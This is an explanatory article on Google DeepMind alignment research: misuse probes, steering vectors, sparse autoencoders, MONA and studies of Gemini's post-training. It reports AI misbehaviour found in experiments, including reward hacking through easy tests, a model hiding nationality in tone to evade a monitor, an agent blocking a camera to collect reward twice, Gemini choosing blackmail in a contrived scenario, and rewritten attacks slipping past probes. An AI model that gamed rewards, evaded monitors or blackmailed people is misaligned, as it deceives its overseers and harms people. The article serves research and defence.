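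The results also depend considerably on chance. The researchers trained each design 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run that did best on separate validation data. When they resampled these runs, the rolling probe beat the older linear and attention probes in more than 99 per cent of comparisons, but they could not distinguish its performance from that of AlphaEvolve's best probe. This is strong evidence that the new designs improve on the old ones, but it does not show which new design is best.

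Probes have clear weaknesses. The rolling probe missed 26 per cent of multi-turn attacks, about twice as many as Flash. It caught known jailbreaks better than Flash, missing 2.4 per cent compared with 8.7 per cent. But when another AI model rewrote attack requests to make them harder to detect, the probe missed 42 per cent and Flash missed 21 per cent. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. So a probe can make casual misuse harder, but it protects poorly against a skilled and persistent attacker.

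Outsiders cannot repeat the cybersecurity experiments, which require Gemini's activations and Google's data. The researchers also tested their designs on public datasets with Gemma 2, a smaller Google model whose weights anyone can download, so outsiders can check those results. The new designs and the ordinary attention probe all beat a simple linear method in these tests, but the tests don't cover the claim about very long prompts.

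### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A false-alarm rate of 0.7 per cent is a problem when almost every prompt is harmless. Suppose users send a million short prompts, 100 of which are attacks. At its measured rates for short prompts, the rolling probe would catch about 91 of the attacks and flag about 7,000 harmless prompts, or 77 for every attack it caught. A service that blocked every flagged prompt would therefore mostly block harmless ones.

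Kramár and colleagues deal with this by combining a probe with a language model in a cascade. The system accepts prompts that score below the probe's lower threshold, flags those that score above its upper threshold, and sends the rest to the language model, which makes the final decision.

In the illustration, the million prompts might divide as follows:

- 969,850 prompts score below the lower threshold, and the system accepts them all. Five are attacks.
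- 150 prompts score above the upper threshold, and the system flags them all. Fifty are attacks and 100 are innocent.
- 30,000 prompts fall in between and go to the language model. Of the 45 attacks among them, it catches 40, and it wrongly flags 300 of the innocent prompts.

Together the two classifiers catch 90 attacks and raise 400 false alarms, compared with 91 attacks and about 7,000 false alarms for the probe alone. If running the probe on a prompt costs a ten-thousandth as much as running the language model, the cascade costs about 3 per cent as much as running the language model on all million prompts. This split of the prompts is hypothetical, and a real one could be less favourable. But the cascade also saves money in practice, because the probe can settle most cases by itself.

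In the researchers' own tests, a cascade of the rolling probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower error than either alone. They report in one place that the cascade passed 8 per cent of prompts to Flash, and in another about 3 per cent. The margins of error overlap, so the cascade's lower cost is much more certain than its advantage in accuracy. Flash also cannot correct the probe's worst mistakes, because it never receives the prompts that the probe confidently accepts.

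### From the research team to production

Shah and Farquhar count the probe research as their team's work. The team's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, had moved most of their effort away from sparse autoencoders, a more elaborate method that simple probes had outperformed. Arthur Conmy proposed the project and ran most of the final tests. János Kramár found that probes could handle long prompts by taking a maximum, and built much of the software the others relied on. Joshua Engels ran the AlphaEvolve searches, while Shah and Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability group, advised.

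The alignment team helped put probes into Gemini, but other people did much of the work. Kramár and colleagues thank a Google workstream called Gemini Introspection for adding probes to production and name 15 people who worked on it, about twice as many as wrote the paper. They describe their own part in the deployment as a collaboration, and Shah and Farquhar write that the alignment team "helped implement" the safeguards.

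Shah and Farquhar call probes a complex change because they affect many parts of the infrastructure that runs Gemini. They do not list the teams that had to change their systems, but the way a probe works suggests what the changes were. The software that runs the model must make the activations from the chosen layer available while it processes a prompt. It must then run the probe quickly enough not to keep users waiting, and pass the score to another system that acts on it. Because a probe is trained on a particular model's activations, Google presumably also has to train a new one for each new Gemini model.

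Shah considers projects of this kind hard to get adopted, but this one was easier because the company had decided that it cared about misuse, the probes cost almost nothing to run, and a production team was ready to install them. The researchers also used resources that outsiders lack: Gemini's activations, samples of real traffic, data from Gemini's post-training, and an unreleased version of Gemini without safety training, which other Google staff maintained.

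Shah and Farquhar of the alignment team also believe the Frontier Safety Framework played a key role in getting Google to develop safeguards well before it needed them, and they give probes as an example. Such a complicated change takes time, so an early start would have been valuable. The documents fit their account. Google DeepMind published the first version of the framework in May 2024 and announced a stricter process the following February for models that reach a critical capability level for misuse (Google DeepMind, 2025). The framework also lists cybersecurity among its main areas of risk.

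But the team helped write the framework and is judging its own work. Google has not said when it began developing probes, so outsiders can't tell how much earlier it started because of the framework. Shah's account of jailbreaks also allows a simpler explanation, that Google saw its models becoming dangerous and reacted. Both explanations could be true, since the framework requires Google to test for dangerous abilities and those tests could have prompted the reaction. The internal decision to fund the work would show which mattered more, but Google has not published it.

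### What Google has and has not disclosed

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings "directly informed" Google's recent, successful deployment of probes against cyberattack misuse in versions of Gemini available to users. They do not claim that Google installed the rolling probe. In their results, "selected" means selected for further experiments, and the production probe could have a different design.

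They do not name the Gemini models or products that have probes, or give a deployment date. Nor do they disclose the thresholds, whether a language model reviews uncertain cases, or what happens to flagged requests. Some of this secrecy is sensible, because the details would help attackers. But Google could publish how often its probes interrupt innocent users, or how many real attacks they have caught, without revealing much about how they work. Without such figures, "successful" may mean only that Google installed the probes and they run without trouble.

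The research also covers only what users type. Kramár and colleagues did not test probes on Gemini's answers or examine whether a probe could detect dangerous help partway through an answer. They leave both to future work. Google may already have unpublished safeguards that check Gemini's answers.

It is harder to know what Google would have done without the alignment team, but it would probably have installed some kind of monitor. Kramár and colleagues describe separate classifiers for unsafe requests and responses as standard among the leading AI companies, and researchers at Anthropic had already published work on probes as monitors that need little compute. The team's more distinctive contribution was a low-compute probe that still works on very long prompts, which may have made it practical for Google to check far more of Gemini's traffic than it could with a language model.

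## Three methods not known to have reached Gemini

Alignment researchers at Google DeepMind have also published three methods that are not known to have reached production. They tried steering vectors on Gemini and dropped them when ordinary prompting worked as well. They tested sparse autoencoders on Gemma and judged them not useful enough to justify most of the interpretability group's effort. In January 2025 they published MONA, a change to how RL assigns rewards, and advised developers not to use it yet. Google may since have adopted any of these methods without announcing it.

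### Steering vectors and the update to Gemini 1.5

A probe only reads a model's activations, but a steering vector changes them. It is a list of numbers that engineers add to the activations at a chosen layer while the model runs, to push its behaviour in some direction, such as towards truthful answers. If x<sub>j</sub> is the list of activations for token j, steering replaces it with

x<sub>j</sub> + c · v

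where v is the steering vector and c sets the strength. The later layers then compute from the altered numbers. A negative c pushes the behaviour the other way. The weights stay the same, so engineers can turn steering on or off without retraining the model.

The simplest way to find v is to run the model on desired and undesired answers and take the average difference between the activations. This worked well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that it did not carry over to Gemini 1.5. Alignment researchers in North America therefore trained v with BiDPO, a two-way form of direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another.

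The researchers used multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions. For each question, let g(v) be the log of the probability Gemini gives the right answer, minus the log of the probability it gives a wrong one, when v is part of its activations. BiDPO adjusts v to reduce

loss = −log σ(d β [g(d v) − g(0)])

In this formula, d is +1 or −1, β is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When d is +1, the loss falls if adding the vector increases the right answer's lead. When d is −1, the loss falls if subtracting the vector reduces that lead. Each update uses eight questions and changes only v.

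Steering would be a useful addition to safety post-training if it could improve on fine-tuning and prompting. The researchers hoped to train a vector from a few dozen examples, which would help Google respond quickly to a new jailbreak. LoRA, the usual way to fine-tune with less compute, trains small additions to the weights, but on a model with 50 layers a LoRA of a common size has about 12,800 times as many parameters as a steering vector.

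The table compares accuracy on TruthfulQA for two successive versions of Gemini 1.5, after each method had learned from 256 training questions.

| Method | First version (Flash) | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 74.6% | 75% |
| Example questions in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
| Steering vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |
| LoRA and steering vector | 93.3% | no further gain |

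The vector did slightly better on the second version than on the first. But the updated model had also become much better at learning from examples in its prompt, so engineers could get the same improvement by writing a longer prompt. The remaining 2.4-point gap between the vector and the prompt could easily be chance, because the researchers tested on only a few hundred questions. A method that requires engineers to alter activations inside the serving system has to do clearly better than a prompt to justify the extra work.

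Most of the other early successes disappeared too. On the first version of Flash, steering had appeared to raise the score on part of HaluEval, a test of whether a model recognises made-up answers, from 25 to 56 per cent. The researchers later found that a labelling error had reversed the correct answer to every question. After they corrected for it, steering left the score unchanged at best. When the first version answered in its own words, Gemini 1.5 Pro rated the steered answers better 56.6 per cent of the time. On the second version, steering made such answers slightly worse, which the researchers confirmed by rating pairs of answers without knowing which was steered. An internal client who had strongly preferred steering to a written instruction now strongly preferred the instruction.

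The researchers also concluded that the multiple-choice questions in the TruthfulQA benchmark were of low quality, and that a vector might have learned superficial patterns in them. The large gain on the first version is therefore weak evidence that steering made Gemini more truthful.

The researchers ended the project. Even if the gains had lasted, the vectors would have been difficult to use in production. When the first version reasoned step by step, they raised the score on TruthfulQA only slightly and lowered it on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. The researchers decided that a production system would have to apply steering only to relevant prompts, and they were still interested in developing one. So they rejected one use of steering on one generation of Gemini, and Google may have tried others. Shah and Farquhar did not mention steering vectors in their July 2026 summary of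 the alignment team's recent work.

### Sparse autoencoders and the change of direction

The team spent much more time on sparse autoencoders. In an early progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers said their two main goals were to scale these autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that tries to break a model's activations into concepts that people can understand. A single number in a token's activations seldom has a clear meaning. An SAE converts the whole list of activations, x, into a much longer list f, in which nearly every entry is zero, and then uses f to produce x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the SAE to reduce

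loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of non-zero entries in f)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors and the second penalises using many entries, with λ setting the balance. Researchers call the entries latents, and some of the team's SAEs had about 131,000 of them. Researchers hoped that each latent would stand for one concept, so that a passage about a Welsh court case might activate one latent for Wales and another for law. They don't have to specify the concepts in advance, so an SAE might reveal something about a model that they had not thought to check.

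It is hard to tell whether an SAE has found the right concepts, because no one has a list of the concepts a language model uses. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the interpretability team looked for a practical test instead. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, they should already do something useful that simpler tools could not.

The researchers chose the task of recognising when a user wants help with something harmful, even if an unfamiliar jailbreak disguises the request. They used the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2. They trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts, some of them harmful requests combined with jailbreaks such as role-play, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. Both sets also contained harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request to count the words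 in an alarming sentence.

The baseline was a linear probe on the raw activations. Smith and colleagues expected it to do well on familiar prompts, because it learns directly from labelled examples, but thought it might also pick up accidental patterns that would mislead it on new ones. They expected a probe limited to a few SAE latents to cope better with new jailbreaks, because it would have less opportunity to learn such patterns.

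The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts, with an AUROC (the probability that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) of 0.999. A probe that used a single latent couldn't fit even the training set properly. A probe that used about 20 latents fitted the training set and did well on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

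They then checked whether their SAEs were at fault. The original SAEs had learned from pretraining text, so the researchers trained them further on conversations, which closed about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. AUROC barely fell on familiar prompts, but on unfamiliar ones it fell by 0.048 with the original SAEs and by 0.039 with the retrained ones. The SAEs were evidently discarding some information the probe needed.

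SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in an early version of the training data, where all the questions were in the harmless set and the harmful examples were all instructions. They noticed this because one of the latents that best separated the two sets seemed to respond to question marks. They corrected the data, which also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was a little unfair to SAEs. But a simpler method might have found the same flaw. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results without SAEs when looking for misleading patterns and poor data.

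Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind's team co-wrote Kantamneni's paper, so it was not an independent check. It does show that they were willing to publish unwelcome results. In the post *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers recall that they had wanted SAEs to win, and that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

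Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who had used SAEs in his own work, objected that detecting harmful intent was a poor test of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce a better classifier than a linear probe. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts, and he saw no strong reason to expect that they would. He also thought that people should expect less of interpretability in general when an ordinary classifier beats an interpretability method.

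Nanda replied that this experiment was only one reason he changed his mind. He said that several other practical applications had failed, that SAEs had shown technical faults such as missing concepts, and that the few successes seemed contrived or limited to discovering things about data. He added that members of his team disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment.

Marks is right that a linear probe can beat SAEs without proving that SAEs find the wrong concepts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) later tested that question more directly, using artificial data built from known features, and found that SAEs recovered only 9 per cent of them. Artificial data may not resemble the inside of a language model, but the result makes it harder to blame the SAEs' poor performance on the choice of task alone. Marks's objection also matters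 less for Gemini, because Google needed a detector that works, and the probe was better and cheaper.

Smith and colleagues said they would give less priority to basic research on SAEs and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. Their group then moved most of its effort elsewhere, but it later released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools that outside researchers can use to study Gemma 3.

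The failed experiment may have contributed to the probes that Google deployed. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well linear probes worked and predicted that companies could use them to monitor their most capable models cheaply. Four of the eight researchers on the SAE work, Conmy, Kramár, Nanda and Shah, later worked on the Gemini probes. They still had a lot to do, because linear probes had scored almost perfectly on fairly short prompts but failed on very long ones.

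Google could also use SAEs to help develop Gemini without running them on Gemini itself. Smith and colleagues pointed out that researchers can inspect a dataset with an SAE trained on Gemma 2, then use the corrected data to train something on a larger model. They did not say that anyone at Google had done this for Gemini's post-training.

### MONA and rewards that ignore the future

MONA (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval) would affect Gemini's weights directly, because it changes what RL rewards. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes the method as a defence against some kinds of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. The usual remedy is to notice the bad behaviour and change the reward, which fails if nobody notices. MONA is meant to work even when the overseer, the person or program that assigns rewards,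 cannot recognise the hack.

MONA deals only with hacks that need at least two steps, where neither step earns the high reward by itself. In ordinary RL, training favours the action a<sub>i</sub> in situation s<sub>i</sub> that maximises

r(s<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>) + E[Σ<sub>j=i+1…T</sub> γ<sup>j−i</sup> r(s<sub>j</sub>, a<sub>j</sub>)]

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the expected total of all later rewards up to the final step T, with γ reducing the value of more distant ones. An action can therefore be worth learning purely because it makes a later reward easier to get. MONA removes the second term and maximises

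r<sup>I</sup>(s<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>) + r<sup>A</sup>(s<sub>i</sub>, a<sub>i</sub>)

where r<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and r<sup>A</sup> is the overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action is likely to be later. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Suppose a model has to write tests for a program that tells whether a number is prime, and then write the program. The overseer rewards the tests for being correct, without checking how much they cover, and rewards the program for passing them. The model could write thorough tests that include both primes and other numbers. Or it could test only primes, so that the right answer is always "yes", and then write a program that always returns "yes". With made-up rewards and γ equal to 1, the two strategies compare as follows.

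| Strategy | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Total under ordinary RL | Value of the first step under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests, honest program | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Easy tests, useless program | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary RL teaches the model to write easy tests, because they lead to a higher reward in the second step. Under MONA, the later reward has no effect on how the model learns to write tests, so the model has no incentive to make them easy. If the overseer also gives some approval for covering more cases, thorough tests score higher. But if easy tests were slightly more likely to be correct and earned 0.95, MONA would also teach the model to write easy tests. That would be a hack within a single step, which only better judgement of the tests would fix.

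Farquhar and colleagues tried this arrangement on Gemini 1.5 Flash, using short Python problems. Flash had already been trained a lot in programming, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to give RL something to improve. They trained it ten times with ordinary RL and ten times with MONA, using the same rewards for each step. Ordinary RL produced higher rewards than MONA, but its programs were worse and did badly on separate, high-quality tests.

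In another experiment, Flash reviewed invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. A second copy of Flash penalised any mention of nationality in that text. The researchers had biased the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time.

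With ordinary RL, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet it almost never triggered the penalty. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a teacher's finances warmly when the applicant was Welsh, the nationality the biased data favoured, and raised doubts when an otherwise identical applicant was English. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, the model's performance fell sharply. With MONA, changing the nationality made little difference, and the model scored about as well as possible without that information.

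It is less clear that the penalty taught the model to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used tone. They think Flash already tended not to mention nationality before the training. The experiment shows that ordinary RL can produce a hidden signal between two steps, but it is weaker evidence that a monitor's penalties will teach a model to evade it.

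A third experiment used a simple simulated grid, without a language model, to study longer sequences. The program earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and a camera was supposed to end the task after the first block. If training took enough future steps into account, the program learned to obstruct the camera's view with one block and collect the reward twice. With MONA, it pushed in one block, as intended. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the program had to look further ahead to do the task well, but there was often a middle range of look-ahead in which it succeeded without cheating.

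MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues repeated the loan experiment with approval based on results. After each rewrite, a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision, and the outcome determined the reward. The hidden signal returned, because the model learned to write summaries whose tone influenced the fixed copy. An overseer using MONA therefore has to predict whether an action will be useful, without seeing its results.

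Predicting can take a lot of resources, and it limits what the model can learn. In 2016 AlphaGo, a DeepMind system that plays the board game Go, beat a leading professional with the help of a move that experts first thought was a mistake and that an overseer would not have approved. The researchers accept that MONA would probably prevent a model from learning such a move, because a brilliant plan and a harmful one can look equally strange beforehand.

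For the models of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought this drawback was too great. They recommended improving monitoring first, because those models were fairly weak and people used them where little could go wrong. They allowed for exceptions where developers could not tolerate even rare hidden failures and did not trust their monitor to catch them all. They also warned that, in current training, developers who include a monitor's verdict in the reward should not use ordinary RL over the whole task unless they can accept that the model may hide its reasoning.

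By December 2025 Shah was more open to using MONA. He told 80,000 Hours that it was plausible companies would use it for their most advanced models if reward hacking over many steps became a serious problem. He said training over long sequences of steps had only really begun that year, and he wasn't sure how serious the problem was. He also guessed that MONA might make current models more capable. Ordinary RL often gives one reward at the end and makes every step that led to it more or less likely, whereas with MONA an overseer can praise good tests and criticise the program that follows. This would take a lot more human effort, and Shah noted that the published experiments did not address it.

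Google would have to change Gemini's RL to use MONA, with the usual risk of harming some unrelated ability. The people running post-training would also have to accept a lower training reward than ordinary RL would achieve, and they could see the benefit only in separate tests that the model had not learned to exploit. The experiments on Flash give them a reason to try MONA, but those experiments used two-step tasks, which are very different from the tasks of an agent that works for hours.

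In July 2026 Shah and Farquhar described MONA as research on overseeing very capable models, without claiming that Google had used it in production. The same summary said that probes had reached production, so the lack of a similar claim for MONA is evidence against its use, but weak evidence because so many mitigations are unpublished. Google could also have adopted only part of the idea, for example by having an overseer score each step of an agent's work while still letting later results influence earlier steps. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish such training from MONA, but it would keep some of the incentive for multi-step hacks.

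## Experiments on Gemini's own post-training, and the access they needed

Steering vectors, sparse autoencoders and MONA were general methods, and the researchers used Google's models mainly to test them. In 2026 the alignment team also published research on Gemini's own post-training. Shah and Farquhar present this as part of the team's move towards work on current Gemini priorities, which it once avoided. The team used to prefer conceptual work that it thought could scale to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person), but by July 2026 it was focusing more on "landing things in production".

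They give three reasons. First, current models probably resemble those that could greatly speed up AI research, so progress on Gemini has a good chance of carrying over. Second, some properties of today's models, such as a chain of thought that people can read, may persist in later ones, so early choices could have lasting effects. Third, if AI advances very quickly, near-future Gemini models may do the research that produces their successors, so these near-future models need to be aligned.

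In December 2025 Shah sounded more doubtful about learning from current models. He said in the 80,000 Hours interview (*Rohin Shah on AGI safety*) that successfully aligning current systems was not much evidence about the problems that first worried him, because today's models are not yet capable enough to cause them. The two positions are compatible if the first models to speed up AI research still resemble Gemini and the harder problems come later. In that case, the new work prepares Google for those first models but much less for superintelligence.

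Shah and Farquhar list three post-training studies under Deep Alignment, the area of work that is supposed to turn these reasons into changes to Gemini. The interpretability team published all three in 2026 as informal research updates.

### Which stage of training matters

A safety researcher who wants to change Gemini's behaviour first has to know which stage of training produces it. For Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, the researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had been through pretraining only. They gave each one SFT with the Gemini mixture, Google's own collection of training examples for that stage, and then stopped. They compared these SFT-only models with the production versions on several kinds of test:

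- **Breaking rules to reach a goal.** A benchmark called ODCV measures how often an agent violates a constraint when it is under strong pressure to perform.
- **Alignment dilemmas.** The researchers adapted Petri, an automated auditing tool, to present each dilemma in a single prompt. Another language model judged how often Gemini made the wrong decision and how often it realised that it was in a test.
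- **Refusals.** They measured how often Gemini refused harmless requests that looked harmful, and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones.
- **Cheating at programming.** Gemini had to make a program run faster, as measured by a timing script that it could not edit. Another model judged how often it cheated.
- **Ordinary use.** The researchers ran 50,000 random prompts from free users of AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models, after removing personal details. Other models checked Gemini's reasoning and answers for various kinds of bad behaviour, although the researchers think many of the cases they flagged were false alarms.

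The SFT-only and production models got very similar results throughout, which the researchers had not expected. They concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT together, not from later stages such as RL.

In this test, Gemini cheated about as often without the RL stage as with it. This is the most surprising result, because developers often blame RL for reward hacking.

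The comparison measures only the net effect of everything after SFT. If an SFT-only model cheats 20 per cent of the time and the production model 21 per cent, the later stages added one point overall, but they could have made cheating more likely in some situations and less likely in others. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. If a model with only pretraining would have cheated 19 per cent of the time, SFT would have contributed almost nothing. One reader of the post asked for a comparison with a pretrained-only model.

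Another reader suggested that Google might be bad at using RL for safety. The experiment cannot rule that out, because a weak or very small safety RL programme would also leave the scores unchanged. The reader added that the tests might miss the properties that RL does affect. The researchers warned against applying the result to other companies' models and said that it might not hold for future versions of Gemini.

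RL could also affect Gemini indirectly. In the next study, the researchers found that a model can pick up traits from another model that writes its SFT examples. If RL has shaped that other model, some of RL's effects may reach Gemini through SFT. The result is therefore clearer evidence of where Google could intervene in a particular model than of where the behaviour first came from.

If the result is right, it is good news for the alignment team, because new datasets can go in at the SFT stage and Shah counts them among the easier safety changes. The researchers wrote that they planned to intervene at this stage in future. They studied two released models without changing either, and did not report that Google had changed a later model because of the result.

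### Why deleting bad examples often fails

If SFT gives Gemini an unwanted trait, the obvious remedy is to find the examples that show the trait and delete them. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, posted on 14 June 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers report that this often works surprisingly badly. They studied three traits that Gemini had after SFT and that other models did not:

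- **Negative emotion.** The researchers repeatedly told Gemini that it was wrong, and another model rated the negative emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
- **Date confusion.** They used 800 prompts that asked for summaries of documents from 2026, and counted how often Gemini doubted that it really was 2026.
- **Blackmail.** They gave Gemini an opportunity to blackmail someone in a highly contrived scenario, and counted how often it took it.

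To find the source of these traits, the researchers compared Gemini 3 Flash with Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which did not show them after its own SFT. They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and prepared four sets of responses. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 had written the original set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the others. The researchers then trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set. Because the prompts and the student model stayed the same, differences between the results probably came from the teacher, the model that wrote the responses.

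Flash still blackmailed and doubted the date when Gemini 3.1 Pro was its teacher, but not when it learned from the original Olmo responses. The results with Kimi and GLM also varied with the teacher. However, teachers showed more date confusion than their students, and less blackmail. The choice of teacher made little difference to negative emotion, which fell when Flash learned from Olmo's prompts instead of Gemini's.

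The researchers next mixed the two sets of responses at random. If a share p of the responses comes from Gemini, and the trait's score depends on that share alone in a straight line, then

expected score = (1 − p) · s<sub>Olmo</sub> + p · s<sub>Gemini</sub>

where s<sub>Olmo</sub> and s<sub>Gemini</sub> are the scores after training on only one set. With scores of 0 and 40 per cent, for instance, a mixture that was one quarter Gemini should give 10 per cent. Date confusion rose smoothly as the share of Gemini responses increased. Blackmail was more erratic and seemed to need fewer Gemini examples.

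They then changed only the responses to selected prompts. For date confusion, they selected the 734 prompts where either model's response mentioned a date.

| Responses to the 734 date prompts | Responses to the other prompts | Date confusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Original Olmo | Present |
| Original Olmo | Gemini | Absent |
| None, prompts deleted | Gemini | Almost the same as with all the Gemini responses |

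Replacing 7 per cent of the responses removed the trait, but deleting the same 7 per cent did almost nothing. The researchers think this is because, without any examples involving dates, Flash generalises from Gemini's related behaviour in the rest of the data. Replacements that show a model calmly accepting a date give Flash different behaviour to imitate.

Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that led to role-play, but almost every other selection of prompts affected it too. For example, adding Gemini's responses to 89 prompts from a safety dataset where one of the models had refused to answer made blackmail more common, even though they were less than 1 per cent of the data. The researchers believe that Gemini blackmails largely because it tends to play a role, and that a student model that learns this tendency also learns to blackmail. Shah had given a similar explanation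 in December, when he told 80,000 Hours that many alarming examples looked to him like an AI playing an incompetent villain from science fiction.

The study began with seven hypotheses about why filters fail. The results weaken several of them, though not equally for every trait.

| Hypothesis | How it would explain the failure | What the results suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Simple generalisation | Examples with a very mild form of the trait get past the filter | Still possible |
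| Subliminal learning | A teacher with the same starting weights passes on traits through unrelated text | Unlikely, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash had different starting weights |
| A persona from pretraining | SFT teaches the model that it is Gemini, and it adopts what it learned about Gemini in pretraining | Unlikely in its simplest form, because the three traits behave differently |
| A persona from post-training | The model works out what kind of assistant would write the remaining examples, and that assistant has the trait | Still possible, with mild support from the random mixtures |
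| Missing guidance | The prompts do not cover the situation in the test, so the model falls back on pretraining | Unlikely for blackmail and date confusion, possible for negative emotion |
| Bad prompts | Some prompts lead to strange generalisation even with perfect responses | Unlikely for blackmail and date confusion, unresolved for negative emotion |
| A trait fixed in pretraining | No SFT data could remove it | Wrong for blackmail and date confusion, though pretraining may contribute to negative emotion |

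The researchers think Olmo probably avoids blackmail only because it is not capable enough to think of it, since it almost never recognised the opportunity. The comparison between teachers still holds, because Flash recognised the opportunity only slightly less often after learning from Olmo's data than after learning from other teachers, and it was then the least likely to act on it.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers made these replacements with Olmo's prompts. They did not try new responses to the prompts in Gemini's own mixture, which Google would have to do to fix a released model. They also could not identify which examples, or which features of those examples, allow a trait to survive filtering, and they call the results preliminary.

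Even so, the finding makes the alignment team's job harder. A safety researcher can ask colleagues to delete some examples and leave everything else unchanged. Replacing the examples means finding or training a teacher that behaves better, then checking that its responses are good in every other way. The researchers do see one advantage in that a desirable behaviour is easier to pass on to later models once a teacher has it. They did not report that anyone had changed the teacher or the SFT data for a released Gemini because of the study.

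### Training Gemini on documents about its good behaviour

The third study, Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, tests a way of adding good behaviour. The researchers wrote a short list of traits they wanted Gemini to have and trained Gemini 3 Flash on two kinds of artificial text.

The first kind imitates pretraining data, with blog posts, emails, research papers and Reddit threads set in a world where Gemini already has the desired traits. Training on such text between pretraining and SFT is called midtraining. The second kind, used in SFT, consists of ordinary conversations in which the assistant shows the traits. The approach closely follows work by Li and colleagues, who found that documents explaining the reasons for a behaviour can help a model apply it more widely.

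Gemini 3.1 Pro produced the conversations in several steps:

1. It took one trait from the list and invented a realistic situation where the trait would matter.
2. It turned the situation into a user's request, which a further step criticised and improved.
3. It answered the request with the trait written into its instructions.
4. In a separate conversation, it revised the answer to express the trait more clearly without exaggerating.
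5. A language model removed unrealistic or poor examples, and another step removed near-duplicates.

The researchers then deleted the instructions that described the trait. They trained Flash only on requests paired with good answers, so it had to learn the trait without instructions.

All the training conversations had a single exchange, and most involved difficult advice. The researchers chose four tests that differed from this data to find out whether Flash had learned something more general. In the first, Flash acted as a therapist while another model played a client with delusions and tried to get Flash to agree with them. The next two gave Flash tools and a reason to misbehave. One was ODCV, and the other created a conflict with Flash's goal or threatened its autonomy, to see whether it would, for example, leak information. In the fourth, an auditing model had five exchanges to provoke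 Flash into violating a particular trait and could change its approach after each reply.

Flash improved on all four tests after SFT with the artificial conversations, by amounts the researchers describe as mild to significant. Midtraining helped on most of the tests, often on top of the gain from SFT. Scores for programming and general conversation hardly changed, so the method passed at least a basic check for side effects.

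The gains on the auditing test are slightly weaker evidence of generalisation than those on the therapist and tool tests, which appear to have guided the design less. The researchers used the auditing test repeatedly to improve their method because its flexible questions made it harder to fit the training too closely to one kind of attack.

Earlier attempts had gone worse. The researchers wanted Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they generated examples where it did. Each example was reasonable, but training on them together made Flash ask for clarification about everything, including "What is 1+1?" The researchers therefore built a tool in which a language model reads batches of data and lists recurring patterns. The tool then merges the lists and counts how often each pattern occurs.

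They used it to investigate why a version of Flash agreed with delusions too often. Many of the training answers opened by validating the user's feelings, which seemed a likely cause. When they removed those answers and retrained the model, Flash opened with such validation less often, in 20 per cent of answers instead of 26, but its score on the therapist test barely changed. The validating answers were therefore probably not the cause.

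Midtraining was especially difficult. The researchers spent many weeks of staff time without a positive result and often made the model much less capable. At first, midtraining made Flash better at describing the desired traits, but Flash did not reliably show them in conversation. Some damage also looked like good behaviour, because a model that can no longer use its tools may fail to carry out a harmful action, and that failure can be counted as a refusal in a safety test. Mixing the artificial conversations with Gemini's ordinary SFT data helped prevent this damage.

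Other groups have found related effects. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding artificial examples of well-behaved AIs to pretraining data made models better aligned, and that this lasted through post-training. The researchers did not need to remove other writing about AI, which complicates the view Shah described, that developers should filter out writing about alignment. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* notes that this and other earlier work had not shown whether the effect extends to the most capable models or survives the training that teaches them to reason.

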